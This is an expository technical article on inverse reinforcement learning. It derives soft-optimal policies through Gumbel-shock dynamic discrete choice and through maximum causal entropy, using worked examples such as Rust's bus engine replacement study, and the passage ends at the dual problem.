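# Maximum causal entropy and soft-optimal policies in inverse reinforcement learning

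## Sequential decisions, entropy and the problem of inferring rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, a researcher starts with records of what drivers, shoppers or skilled machine operators did, and looks for a reward function that would account for it. The inferred function can help predict what the same people would do in circumstances that the records do not cover. Engineers can also use it to train a machine on a task whose goal nobody knows how to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps model that is the largest published application they know of. The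 model has 360 million parameters, was fitted to 110 million trips, and infers how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another.

People are not perfectly consistent in their choices, and an observer rarely sees everything that influences them. Inferring rewards from choices therefore requires a model of how rewards produce choices that look partly random. In the most widely used model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value, which is computed recursively using a smooth function, the log-sum-exp, in place of the standard maximum. A policy of this form is called soft-optimal. Machine learning researchers mostly derive it through maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular formulation of IRL.

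### Markov decision processes

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a from a finite list, receives the reward r(s,a) and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. In the standard theory, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

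Two functions describe how good a position is under the best possible play. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted total from taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. The state value V(s) is the same total when the first action is optimal too. Each determines the other:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = max Q(s,a)

The sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over actions a. Substituting the first line into the second gives the Bellman equation, in which V appears on both sides. Value iteration solves it by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Because γ is below 1, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the only solution. The results are the ordinary values, as opposed to the soft values that come from log-sum-exp.

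Take a worker with two actions, staying in an old job or retraining. Staying pays 1 and leaves the worker in the old job. Retraining pays 0 this period and leads to a new job that pays 2 in every later period, with no further decisions. Let γ be 0.9. The new job is then worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 and so on, which sums to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. Retraining is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18. Staying for one period and retraining afterwards is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. So V is 18 in the old job and the optimal action is to retrain, although staying pays more today. (If retraining could fail, the 20 would give way to an average of 20 and the value of still being in the old job, weighted by the probabilities P.)

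The optimal policy here puts probability 1 on retraining. This is typical because a policy that mixes two actions can be optimal only if their values are exactly equal, and a small change in almost any reward breaks the tie. Rawat and Rust describe the best action as generically unique.

### Why optimal behaviour is a poor statistical model

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the inverse problem to machine learning in this setting. The researcher knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, observes either a whole policy or a finite set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and wants to infer the reward function r. The paper characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy and treat as a key issue for every algorithm they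 propose.

The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action value zero and every policy optimal, including the observed one. Excluding the zero reward does not help much. In the worker's case, suppose the old job pays x and the other payments stay fixed. Staying for good is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, which is less than 18 whenever x is below 1.8. An observer who sees the worker retrain can therefore infer only that x is at most 1.8. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to prefer the candidate reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which leads to an efficiently solvable linear program.

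That remedy assumes that the behaviour is optimal. Recorded behaviour seldom is, and this creates a different problem for the standard theory. A statistician would normally choose the reward that maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the recorded data. For trajectories, this is a product of the factors π(a|s), one for each recorded choice, and transition probabilities that do not involve the reward. Suppose that a hundred workers face the choice above, and ninety-nine retrain and one stays. The model gives staying probability zero for any x below 1.8 and retraining probability zero for any x above it, and a single zero factor makes the whole product zero. The likelihood can be positive only at x = 1.8, where the two actions tie and the theory does not restrict how often people take either.

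With this method, one dissenter outweighs the evidence from ninety-nine people and leads to the perverse conclusion that everyone was indifferent. The all-zero reward still fits the data because it also makes the actions tie, but a reward under which retraining is clearly better does not. Rawat and Rust call this problem "statistical degeneracy". People in the same observed state typically make different choices, which a deterministic policy cannot account for.

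Noise also hurts methods that never compute a likelihood. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) simulated a hovering helicopter, generated five imperfect flights by adding noise to the actions of an optimal controller, and trained a maximum-margin method on them. Such methods look for a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) under which the demonstration beats every alternative by a margin. The resulting controller did badly on the true cost. They explain that no cost function has an optimal flight matching the demonstrated ones. Because they added the noise themselves, the test isolates this mechanism but does not measure how much it matters for human pilots.

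A usable model has to give every action some positive probability. It seems more reasonable to make errors rarer as they lose more reward than to make them all equally likely, and the usual function for doing so is the softmax. The simplest alternative is to assume that people take the optimal action most of the time and pick at random otherwise. The likelihood then depends on the reward only through which action is best, so the frequency of mistakes carries no information about how much reward they lose.

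### Entropy, log-sum-exp and softmax

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain a random choice is. For action probabilities π(a|s) in a state s it is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

with natural logarithms and the convention that 0 log 0 is 0. A policy that always takes the same action has entropy 0. With n actions the largest possible value is log n, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. For two actions that ceiling is log 2, about 0.693.

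Now take n numbers x, such as the values of n actions, and a positive number σ, the temperature. The softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(x(a)/σ) / Σ exp(x(b)/σ)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Every probability is positive, and better actions get more of it. The logarithm of the odds between two actions a and b equals (x(a) − x(b))/σ, so what matters is the gap between their values, measured in units of σ. Log-sum-exp turns the same numbers into a single number:

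L(x) = σ log Σ exp(x(a)/σ)

Two lines of algebra show why it serves as a stand-in for the maximum. Call the largest of the numbers m. The sum contains the term exp(m/σ), and its other terms are positive, so the sum is at least exp(m/σ). None of its n terms exceeds exp(m/σ), so the sum is at most n exp(m/σ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by σ gives

m ≤ L(x) ≤ m + σ log n

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states the bound for σ = 1. The upper limit is reached when all n numbers are equal. Kang also notes that adding a constant to every x raises log-sum-exp by that constant and leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

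As σ falls to zero, the slack σ log n in the bound vanishes, so log-sum-exp approaches the maximum. The softmax then puts all its probability on the best action, or splits it equally among the best actions if several tie. As σ grows, the differences between the numbers have less and less effect, and the softmax approaches the uniform distribution. Log-sum-exp grows without limit, but the difference between it and σ log n approaches the average of the numbers.

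The worker's two action values, 18 for retraining and 17.2 for staying, give the following.

| Temperature σ | Probability of retraining | Entropy | Log-sum-exp | Upper bound 18 + σ log 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 18.000 | 18.069 |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.619 | 18.371 | 18.693 |
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.692 | 24.540 | 24.931 |

At σ = 1, about 30% of workers stay. A record of 99 workers who retrain and one who stays no longer has probability zero, and it suggests a lower temperature or a larger difference in value between retraining and staying.

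The three quantities fit together. The definition of the softmax gives σ log p(a) = x(a) − L(x) for every action. Averaging both sides with the probabilities p, and rearranging, gives

L(x) = Σ p(a) x(a) + σ H(p)

Log-sum-exp is therefore the average value of a softmax choice plus σ times the entropy of that choice. In the middle row of the table, the average value is 17.752 and the entropy is 0.619, which add up to 18.371. Log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum because it includes this bonus for randomness, which both derivations of the soft-optimal policy use.

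The soft Bellman recursion keeps the equation for Q and changes the one for V:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The soft-optimal policy is the softmax over the Q that solves this pair. The table applies log-sum-exp and softmax once, to ordinary values, but the recursion also replaces the maximum with log-sum-exp at every future state, so the action values change along with the probabilities. Rawat and Rust note that the soft values converge to the ordinary ones as σ falls to zero. Ziebart and colleagues note that their algorithm becomes ordinary value iteration if the maximum replaces log-sum-exp.

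The word "softmax" has two meanings in this literature. Ziebart and colleagues define it as log Σ exp f(x), which is a single number, while current machine learning uses it for the list of probabilities. When their paper writes V as the softmax of Q, it means the log-sum-exp of Q in modern terms, with σ equal to 1. Rawat and Rust use "softmax" for the probabilities but also give "soft max function" as a name for log-sum-exp. Economists avoid the ambiguity by calling the probabilities the multinomial logit and log-sum-exp the log-sum.

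### Two explanations of noisy choice

Two research traditions arrived at these equations, econometrics first. Daniel McFadden's work of 1973 treated single choices among discrete options, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices, now called dynamic discrete choice (DDC). In Rust's model the agent sees a random shock to each action's payoff that the observer does not see. The agent always takes the best action, and its choices look random only because the observer lacks this information. Machine learning took up the problem with Ng and Russell in 2000, and the explanation that Ziebart and colleagues gave a decade later starts from the observer instead. Following a principle that E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957, the observer adopts "the least committed" distribution that agrees with the known facts, meaning the one with the highest entropy. Maximum causal entropy adapts this principle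 to choices made one after another. The policy is then random because the observer assumes no more than the data show. Economists mostly use the inferred rewards to predict the effects of policies that no government has tried, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark, while machine learning researchers mostly use them to train agents. Many machine learning papers also describe the entropy term as something the demonstrator enjoys. Gleave and Toyer, for example, write of a demonstrator who maximises return plus a bonus for randomising. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. The objection is fair when entropy is treated as the demonstrator's preference, but it does not apply when entropy is a rule for the observer, who makes no claim about what the demonstrator enjoys.

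## How extreme-value shocks produce the soft Bellman recursion

The econometric derivation starts with a single decision, in which an agent chooses among a few actions. Each action's value is the sum of Q(a), which an observer can work out, and a shock ε(a), which only the agent sees. For a commuter choosing between bus and car, the shock might reflect a sore knee or a tip about roadworks. The agent takes the action with the largest total value. The observer knows only Q and the distribution of the shocks, so can at best give each action a probability. McFadden's static model has this form. With one particular distribution for the shocks, the probabilities are exactly the softmax.

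### One choice with Gumbel shocks

The distribution in question is the Gumbel, or type I extreme-value, distribution. The name comes from its use as an approximation to the largest of many independent draws. A Gumbel variable with location m and scale σ is at most x with probability

F(x) = exp(−exp(−(x − m)/σ))

The Gumbel density peaks at m and has a longer tail on the right. Its mean is m + Cσ, where C is Euler's constant, about 0.577 (usually written γ, which here is the discount factor). Its standard deviation is about 1.28σ. Setting m = −Cσ makes the mean zero. Adding a constant to a Gumbel variable only shifts its location, so Q(a) + ε(a) is also Gumbel, with mean Q(a).

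Suppose that the shocks to different actions are independent, have mean zero and share the scale σ. To keep the formulas short, write

u_a(x) = exp(−(x − Q(a))/σ − C)

The total for action a is then at most x with probability exp(−u_a(x)). The largest total is at most x only if every total is. By independence the probability of that is the product of the separate probabilities, exp(−U(x)), where U(x) is the sum of u_a(x) over all actions. Taking the common factor out of the sum gives

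U(x) = exp(−x/σ − C) Σ exp(Q(a)/σ) = exp(−(x − L)/σ − C)

with L = σ log Σ exp(Q(a)/σ). This is the formula for u_a again, with L in place of Q(a). So the largest total is itself a Gumbel variable with scale σ, and its mean is L, the log-sum-exp of the action values.

The probability that a particular action wins takes one more step. The density of action a's total at x is u_a(x) exp(−u_a(x))/σ. Multiplying it by the probability that all the other totals lie below x gives u_a(x) exp(−U(x))/σ, which is the same as

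[u_a(x)/U(x)] × [U(x) exp(−U(x))/σ]

Everything involving x cancels in the first bracket, leaving exp(Q(a)/σ)/Σ exp(Q(b)/σ), the softmax probability p(a). The second bracket is the density of the largest total, which integrates to 1. Action a therefore has the largest total with probability p(a).

Because the expression splits into a factor for the winner and a factor for the size of the winning total, the two are independent. Whichever action the agent chooses, its expected total is L. Subtracting Q(a) leaves the expected shock of an action, given that the agent chose it:

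E[ε(a) | a chosen] = L − Q(a) = −σ log p(a)

Kang proves the same identities for σ = 1 and obtains the last by computing the conditional expectation directly. The expected shock of the chosen action, averaged over the actions, is σ times the entropy of the choice.

Take two actions with values 1 and 0, and let σ be 1. The log-sum-exp is log(e + 1), or 1.313.

| | Action worth 1 | Action worth 0 |
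|---|---|---|
| Probability that the agent chooses it | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Expected shock when chosen | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| Expected shock when not chosen | −0.852 | −0.483 |
| Expected total when chosen | 1.313 | 1.313 |

The second action's value is one unit lower, so the agent chooses it only when its shock exceeds the first action's by more than one unit. Its shock therefore averages 1.313 when the agent chooses it, although each action's shock averages zero overall. An agent who had to choose before seeing the shocks would take the first action and expect 1. Seeing the shocks first raises that expectation by 0.313.

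### From one choice to a sequence

When decisions affect later ones, an agent who expects shocks in every future period should allow for them when valuing the future. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, therefore makes the shocks part of the state in the agent's decision problem. Rust objects to computing the optimal policy without shocks and then adding an error term to each choice. He argues that this is internally inconsistent, because the theory assumes an agent who optimises while the statistics assume one who departs from the optimum at random.

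In each period, the agent first sees the state s and a list of shocks ε, one for each action. It then acts and collects its payoff. The next state s' then arises with probability P(s'|s,a), and a new list of shocks ε' comes with it. So when the agent acts, it knows the current shocks but only the distribution of next period's shocks.

Three assumptions turn this set-up into the soft Bellman recursion. One is that shocks are additive: action a pays r(s,a) + ε(a), so each shock raises or lowers the payoff of its own action and has no other effect on payoffs. Let V(s,ε) be the value of the agent's position once it has seen the shocks. The Bellman equation is then

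V(s,ε) = max [r(s,a) + ε(a) + γ E(V(s',ε') | s,ε,a)]

If today's shocks help forecast tomorrow's state or shocks, the value of the future in the last term depends on ε in a way that nobody knows before solving the whole problem.

Conditional independence removes this dependence. Rust assumes that the joint distribution of tomorrow's state and shocks is a product of two factors:

q(ε'|s') P(s'|s,a)

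Today's shocks can affect tomorrow's state only through the agent's action, and once tomorrow's state is known, they give no further information about tomorrow's shocks. The expected discounted future value therefore depends only on s and a. It equals γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), where V(s) is the average of V(s,ε) over the shocks.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Discrete Control Processes* (Rust, 1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1988, gives the general theory. It shows that a slightly weaker condition is enough, in which tomorrow's shocks may also depend on today's observed state and action, as long as today's shocks do not enter the formula. The paper also explains that averaging over the shocks produces a bounded function, so the standard proof that a Bellman equation has exactly one solution applies. That proof requires bounded values, and V(s,ε) is unbounded because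 Gumbel shocks have no upper or lower limit.

The remaining assumption is that the shocks follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, independently across actions, with mean zero and a common scale σ. For a general shock distribution, the probability of an action equals the rate at which the expected maximum rises with that action's value, because a small increase in Q(a) benefits the agent only when it chooses a. Rust uses this result and credits it to Williams and to Daly and Zachary. In the example above, raising the better action's value from 1 to 1.01 raises the expected maximum by about 0.0073, which is the action's probability, 0.731, times 0.01. The Gumbel assumption is needed only to give the expected maximum and the choice probabilities in closed form. Normal shocks, for example, would require numerical integration.

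### The recursion and its solution

With additive shocks and conditional independence, the agent's problem at each date looks like a single choice:

V(s,ε) = max [Q(s,a) + ε(a)], where Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) is the average of this maximum over the shocks. For Gumbel shocks the average is the log-sum-exp of the action values:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

This is the soft Bellman recursion. The agent's choice probabilities are the softmax of the same action values, and these probabilities form the soft-optimal policy. In this derivation, the soft value V(s) is the payoff the agent can expect from state s just before seeing the period's shocks, given that it will respond optimally to these and later shocks.

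McFadden's static model is the special case in which actions do not influence the next state. The term γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') is then the same for every action and cancels from the softmax, leaving only the immediate rewards. When actions do influence the next state, the choice probabilities also depend on each action's discounted expected future value.

The worker who can stay in an old job or retrain shows the recursion at work. Staying pays 1, retraining leads to a new job worth 20, and γ is 0.9. Now add mean-zero Gumbel shocks with σ = 1 in every period. The new job involves no more decisions, so its shocks average out and retraining is still worth 18. Staying is worth 1 + 0.9V, where V is the soft value of being in the old job, and V has to satisfy

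V = log(exp(18) + exp(1 + 0.9V))

The solution is V = 18.554. Staying is worth 17.698, compared with 17.2 in the problem without shocks, because a worker who stays gets a new pair of shocks next period and can retrain if they make retraining the better choice. About 57% of workers in the old job retrain each period.

A proof that the recursion always has exactly one solution needs two properties of log-sum-exp: it never falls when one of its inputs rises, and adding a constant to every input adds the same constant to the result. Let T(V) stand for the right-hand side of the recursion, with Q computed from V:

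T(V)(s) = σ log Σ exp([r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')]/σ)

If d is the largest difference between any two guesses V and W in any state, then V(s') ≤ W(s') + d for every s'. The probabilities P(s'|s,a) sum to 1, so each action value computed from V exceeds the one computed from W by at most γd. By the two properties, T(V)(s) ≤ T(W)(s) + γd. Swapping V and W gives the same bound in the other direction, so T(V) and T(W) differ by at most γd in any state. This makes T a contraction, so applying it repeatedly makes every guess converge to the same solution, as in ordinary value iteration.

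Rust's proof of the contraction does not use log-sum-exp, so it also covers other shock distributions. For any given list of shocks, the maxima of two functions over actions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions at any one action, and averaging over the shocks preserves that bound.

In the worker's problem, starting from the ordinary value of 18, successive passes give 18.371, 18.487, 18.529 and 18.544. The error falls faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.9 because the problem ends when the worker retrains. A discount factor near 1 can make the method very slow. The bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in error after 44 passes for γ = 0.9, but only after about 46,000 for γ = 0.9999. Rust used γ = 0.9999 for monthly decisions and solved the equations with a version of Newton's method, which took two steps and about a minute on an IBM PC.

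The assumption that shocks average zero is a convenience. If every shock instead has mean μ, the equation for V gains a term μ, and so does every later value of V inside it. All state values therefore rise by μ + γμ + γ²μ + ⋯ = μ/(1 − γ). All action values rise by γμ/(1 − γ), as Kang notes for σ = 1, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. A Gumbel variable with location zero has mean 0.577σ, so for γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, leaving that mean in the recursion raises V by 5.77 and Q by 5.19.

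This holds only if the mean is the same for every action and in every state. If the worker's old job had shocks with mean 0.577 and the new job had none, the shocks would act like a pay rise for staying. This is easy to overlook in problems that end, where a positive mean rewards the agent for each extra period it continues.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Rust applied the model to the decisions of Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher gave Rust monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on 104 of the buses, a sample of 8,156 monthly observations with 60 engine replacements.

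Each month Zurcher either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it with a rebuilt one. The state s is the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine costs c(s), which covers maintenance, fuel, insurance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs a fixed amount plus c(0), the running cost of a fresh engine. During the month the mileage advances by zero, one or two steps, starting from s if he keeps the engine and from zero if he replaces it.

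Without shocks, the optimal policy is a threshold rule that keeps every engine below a certain mileage and replaces every engine above it. Across the whole fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at mileages from about 82,000 to 387,000. As Conlon points out in the teaching slides *Single-agent dynamic optimization models*, a threshold cannot explain why one engine is replaced while another with more miles stays in service. The Gumbel shocks can explain this, and Rust interprets them in practical terms. A component failure makes keeping the engine less attractive, while a driver's report that the bus runs smoothly makes keeping it more attractive. If every service bay is full, replacement becomes less attractive.

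Rust chose the parameters that maximise the likelihood, solving the recursion again for each set he tried. Choices reveal costs only relative to σ, because multiplying all rewards and all shocks by the same number doesn't change any decision. The estimates are therefore in units of σ, and Rust converted them to dollars using the garage's figures for the cost of an engine. The table gives the results for a linear cost function and γ = 0.9999, with standard errors in brackets.

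| | Newer buses (1979–1983) | Older buses (1975) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly observations | 3,864 | 4,292 |
| Estimated replacement cost, in units of σ | 11.73 (2.60) | 10.08 (1.58) |
| Actual replacement cost | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Implied σ | $810 | $746 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles | $3.75 | $1.70 |

(The printed estimates for the newer buses multiply out to $3.91 rather than $3.75.) In the records, Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles earlier on average than the older buses' engines, even though a new engine for the newer buses cost about a quarter more. On the estimates in the last row, he did so because he expected the newer buses' running costs to climb more than twice as fast. For the newer buses, the shocks have a standard deviation of about $1,040, which is large compared with the extra $225 a month it costs to run an engine with 300,000 miles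 instead of a new one.

Rust also asked Zurcher which of several estimated curves best described his practice. He picked the curves from the linear and square-root cost functions, in which the monthly chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% after 350,000 miles. His opinion mattered because few engines ran past 300,000 miles, and curves that rose steeply or turned down beyond that mileage fitted the data almost as well.

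To test whether Zurcher looked ahead, Rust fitted the model again with γ = 0, which counts only current costs. The forward-looking version fitted better, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. For all 104 buses together, the p-value is about 0.0004 (Rust's table has 0.0035, which does not match the test statistic beside it). Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the estimation and found a rounding error in the original mileage data for months with replacements. Correcting it changed the estimates modestly and the test results very little.

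The evidence for foresight depends on the linear cost function, though. As Rust allowed more flexible shapes, the advantage of the forward-looking version shrank, and it disappeared when c could be any function of mileage. The choice between the versions still affects predictions. Both predict similar numbers of engine purchases at the actual price, but the version with γ = 0 predicts that demand is much more sensitive to price changes.

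### When shocks persist

Mileage is a crude measure of an engine's condition. Some engines are better built than others and stay better, and a mechanic who notices a worn part this month will still know about it next month. If the shocks represent such information, they persist, and conditional independence fails.

Rust tested for this by adding last month's decision to the model. If the assumption holds, that decision should not help to predict this month's choice among engines with the same mileage. The test rejected the assumption for the newer buses (p = 0.004) and overwhelmingly for both groups together, but found no strong evidence against it for the older buses (p = 0.15). Rust suspects that lasting differences between buses are responsible, and suggests splitting the fleet into more uniform groups. The explanation of the replacement puzzle compares the older and newer buses, so it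 relies partly on a sample in which the assumption fails.

Persistent shocks first undermine the derivation in the agent's own decision problem. If an engine that runs smoothly this month will also run smoothly next month, it is worth more to the agent than this month's saving. The continuation value therefore depends on ε, so the total value of each action is no longer a fixed number plus a Gumbel shock. The expected maximum then need not be a log-sum-exp, and the choice probabilities need not be a softmax.

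The observer also faces a separate selection problem. Suppose half of all engines are sound and half are poor, and a manager replaces 1% of the sound ones and 5% of the poor ones each month, whatever their mileage. Among new engines, the average replacement rate is 3%. After 60 months, most of the poor engines have been replaced, and about 92% of the original engines still running are sound. The average rate among them has therefore dropped to 1.3%, even though no engine has changed. An observer who knows only the mileage and assumes fresh shocks every month would wrongly conclude that engines become cheaper to keep as they age.

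Dropping conditional independence makes both the agent's problem and the observer's likelihood harder to compute. The agent's problem has to include the shocks in the state. With 20 grid points for each of the two shocks, Rust's 90 mileage states become 36,000. Rawat and Rust note that the work of each Newton step grows with the cube of the number of states, so without further shortcuts this 400-fold increase means 64 million times the work. The likelihood is also no longer a product of the probabilities π(a|s), because each past choice gives information about the shocks behind the next one. The observer has to integrate over whole histories of shocks, which involves at least 100 unknown quantities for a bus with 100 monthly records.

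Rawat and Rust describe conditional independence as a restrictive assumption that is popular because it simplifies computation. They mention recursive integration methods that allow correlated shocks, but consider them still burdensome. They also point to Bayesian methods, which simulate the unobserved shocks along with the parameters and so can relax the extreme-value assumption too.

A compromise that needs less computation is to keep the independent Gumbel shocks and add a persistent hidden variable with only a few values, such as whether an engine is sound or poor. With two values, the 90 states become 180. The agent sees the hidden variable, so the soft Bellman recursion holds exactly in the larger problem, but the observer, who does not see it, still has to average the likelihood over its possible values.

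## Causal entropy and the policy that maximises it

The entropy derivation needs only an observer who has records of states and actions, knows how actions lead to new states, and applies Jaynes's principle to certain averages in the records. It doesn't assume shocks or an agent who maximises anything. But when choices are sequential, several quantities could count as the entropy of the actions, and they lead to different policies.

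### Conditioning on the past only

Let S stand for the states s_0, …, s_{T−1} that an agent passes through in T steps, and A for its actions. The ordinary conditional probability of A given S is a product of factors P(a_t | S, a_0, …, a_{t−1}), one per step. Each factor conditions on the whole of S, including states that the agent had not yet reached when it acted. Causally conditioned probability leaves those out:

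P(A‖S) = Π P(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1})

Ziebart and colleagues took this definition from information theory, where Gerhard Kramer introduced it in 1998, building on James Massey's 1990 work, and used it to analyse communication channels with feedback. Like someone making decisions in an uncertain environment, the sender in such a channel learns what has arrived so far before choosing the next symbol, but cannot know what will arrive later.

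Suppose it rains on half of all afternoons, and a commuter decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Under ordinary conditioning, a model can have the commuter carry it on exactly the days when it later rains. The commuter then carries an umbrella half the time and never gets wet, which would require a perfect forecast. Causal conditioning rules this out because the morning's choice can depend only on what has happened by then.

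Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A‖S). It equals the sum, over steps, of the uncertainty about each action given the states and actions so far:

H(A‖S) = Σ H(a_t | s_0, …, s_t, a_0, …, a_{t−1})

Causal entropy is never smaller than the ordinary conditional entropy, because also knowing future states can only reduce uncertainty on average. The gap can be large, as in the problem of the worker who stays or retrains. About 57% of workers in the old job retrain each period, so a single choice has an entropy of 0.68. But next period's job reveals which action the worker took, so the entropy of that choice given the whole sequence of states is zero.

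Another candidate is the entropy of the whole trajectory, including the states. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart and Maas, 2008) used it in an earlier model. Gleave and Toyer show that this trajectory entropy equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. Maximising it therefore favours actions with unpredictable results, even if the demonstrations contain no evidence that the demonstrator prefers risk.

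### The optimisation problem

The averages that the policy has to reproduce are those of features. A feature is a number that the observer can compute from a state and an action, such as the minutes a driver spends in traffic or the miles driven on a motorway. Let f(s,a) be the list of features, and let F be the list of their average discounted totals in the demonstrations. The problem is then to choose a policy that

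maximises Σ γ^t E[−log π_t(a_t|s_t)]

subject to E[Σ γ^t f(s_t,a_t)] = F

where both expectations assume that the agent follows π and that states change according to the known probabilities P(s'|s,a). In the 2010 paper γ is 1, and the objective is exactly the causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer discount the entropy along with the features, so later choices count for less.

Feature matching is useful because, if the demonstrator's unknown reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the demonstrator's feature totals earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Usually no optimal policy has these totals, as Ziebart and colleagues note, but many stochastic policies do. Maximising causal entropy selects one of them.

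The formula above lets each action depend only on the current state and the time, although causal conditioning would allow the full history. Heim (2019), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows why this matters with an example of ships that enter a channel from the east or west and then turn in a direction that depends on their origin. A policy that depends only on the current position has to predict an even split. Heim presents the restriction to the current state as an assumption, but it does not lower the maximum in the problem as stated, because once the state is known, the past has no bearing on future features or transitions. To predict the ships' turns, the observer has to include their origin in the state.

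### From the Lagrangian to the backward recursion

The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the matching requirement with a penalty. Each feature gets a multiplier, which can be positive or negative, and θ denotes the list of them. Writing θ·f for the features' sum weighted by θ, the Lagrangian is

Λ(π,θ) = E[Σ γ^t (θ·f(s_t,a_t) − log π_t(a_t|s_t))] − θ·F

For a fixed θ, the next task is to find the policy that makes this as large as possible. Consider a small increase in π_t(a|s), the probability of one action in one state at one time. It has no effect on anything before step t. Its effect afterwards depends on what follows the action, so let G_t(s,a) be the expected total of θ·f − log π from step t+1 onwards, discounted back to step t. Let ρ_t(s) be γ^t times the probability of being in s at step t. The probabilities in each state must also sum to 1, which requires a multiplier μ_t(s)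 for each state and time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ρ_t(s) [θ·f(s,a) + G_t(s,a) − log π_t(a|s) − 1] + μ_t(s) = 0

The −1 comes from differentiating −π log π. Now define Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + G_t(s,a), divide by ρ_t(s) and rearrange:

log π_t(a|s) = Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s), where V_t(s) = 1 − μ_t(s)/ρ_t(s)

V_t(s) is the same for every action, and its only role so far is to make the probabilities sum to 1. That requirement determines it:

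V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s,a))

The policy is therefore a softmax over Q. Computing Q still seems to require a sum over all possible futures, but the same equation removes this difficulty. At step t+1, the expected total still to come after action a' in state s' is Q_{t+1}(s',a') − log π_{t+1}(a'|s'), and by the formula for the policy this equals V_{t+1}(s') whichever action the agent takes. So G_t(s,a) is the discounted average of V_{t+1} over next states, and

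Q_t(s,a) = θ·f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s')

At the last step there is no future reward, so Q is θ·f(s,a). Working backwards from there gives Q, V and the policy at every step.

A zero derivative does not by itself guarantee a maximum. Here it does, because of a property of log-sum-exp. If p is the softmax of some numbers x and q is any other distribution, then

Σ q(a) x(a) + H(q) = log Σ exp(x(a)) − Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a))

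The last sum is the relative entropy of q and p, which is positive unless they are equal. Softmax is therefore the best choice at the last step and, by backward induction, at every earlier step.

This is the soft Bellman recursion with σ = 1 and a finite number of steps, with θ·f(s,a) in place of the reward r(s,a), which is why the multipliers can be read as reward weights. Gleave and Toyer call this reading "somewhat" justified, and their caution is reasonable because the multipliers were introduced only to enforce a set of averages. Setting σ = 1 loses no generality, since multiplying θ, Q and V by σ gives the recursion with temperature σ and reward weights σθ. The data therefore determine the weights only relative to σ, just as Rust could estimate costs only in units of σ.

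The argument does not require the actions to come from an agent with goals. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2013) uses the principle to estimate how an unknown system responds to actions. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, present the principle as a general way to estimate an unknown process from its interaction with a known one. Its applications include inferring rewards and computing equilibrium strategies in sequential games.

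All else being equal, the policy also gives higher probability to actions that keep more options open, so it is less neutral than the phrase "assume as little as possible" might suggest. Suppose that an agent can either stop at once or continue to a choice between two actions, after which the episode ends. With all weights at zero and no discounting, stopping has a Q of 0 and continuing has a Q of log 2, so the policy continues with probability 2/3. Heim writes that the policy should choose evenly in any state that never appears in the demonstrations. In general it does not, because some actions keep more options open than others and because weights learned elsewhere apply to the features of the unseen state.

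### When finite weights exist

The derivation found the best policy for a given θ. It remains to find a θ whose policy matches the observed features. The standard route is the dual problem, which minimises the maximised Lagrangian over θ:

g(θ) = max Λ(π,θ) = E[V_0(s_0)] − θ·F
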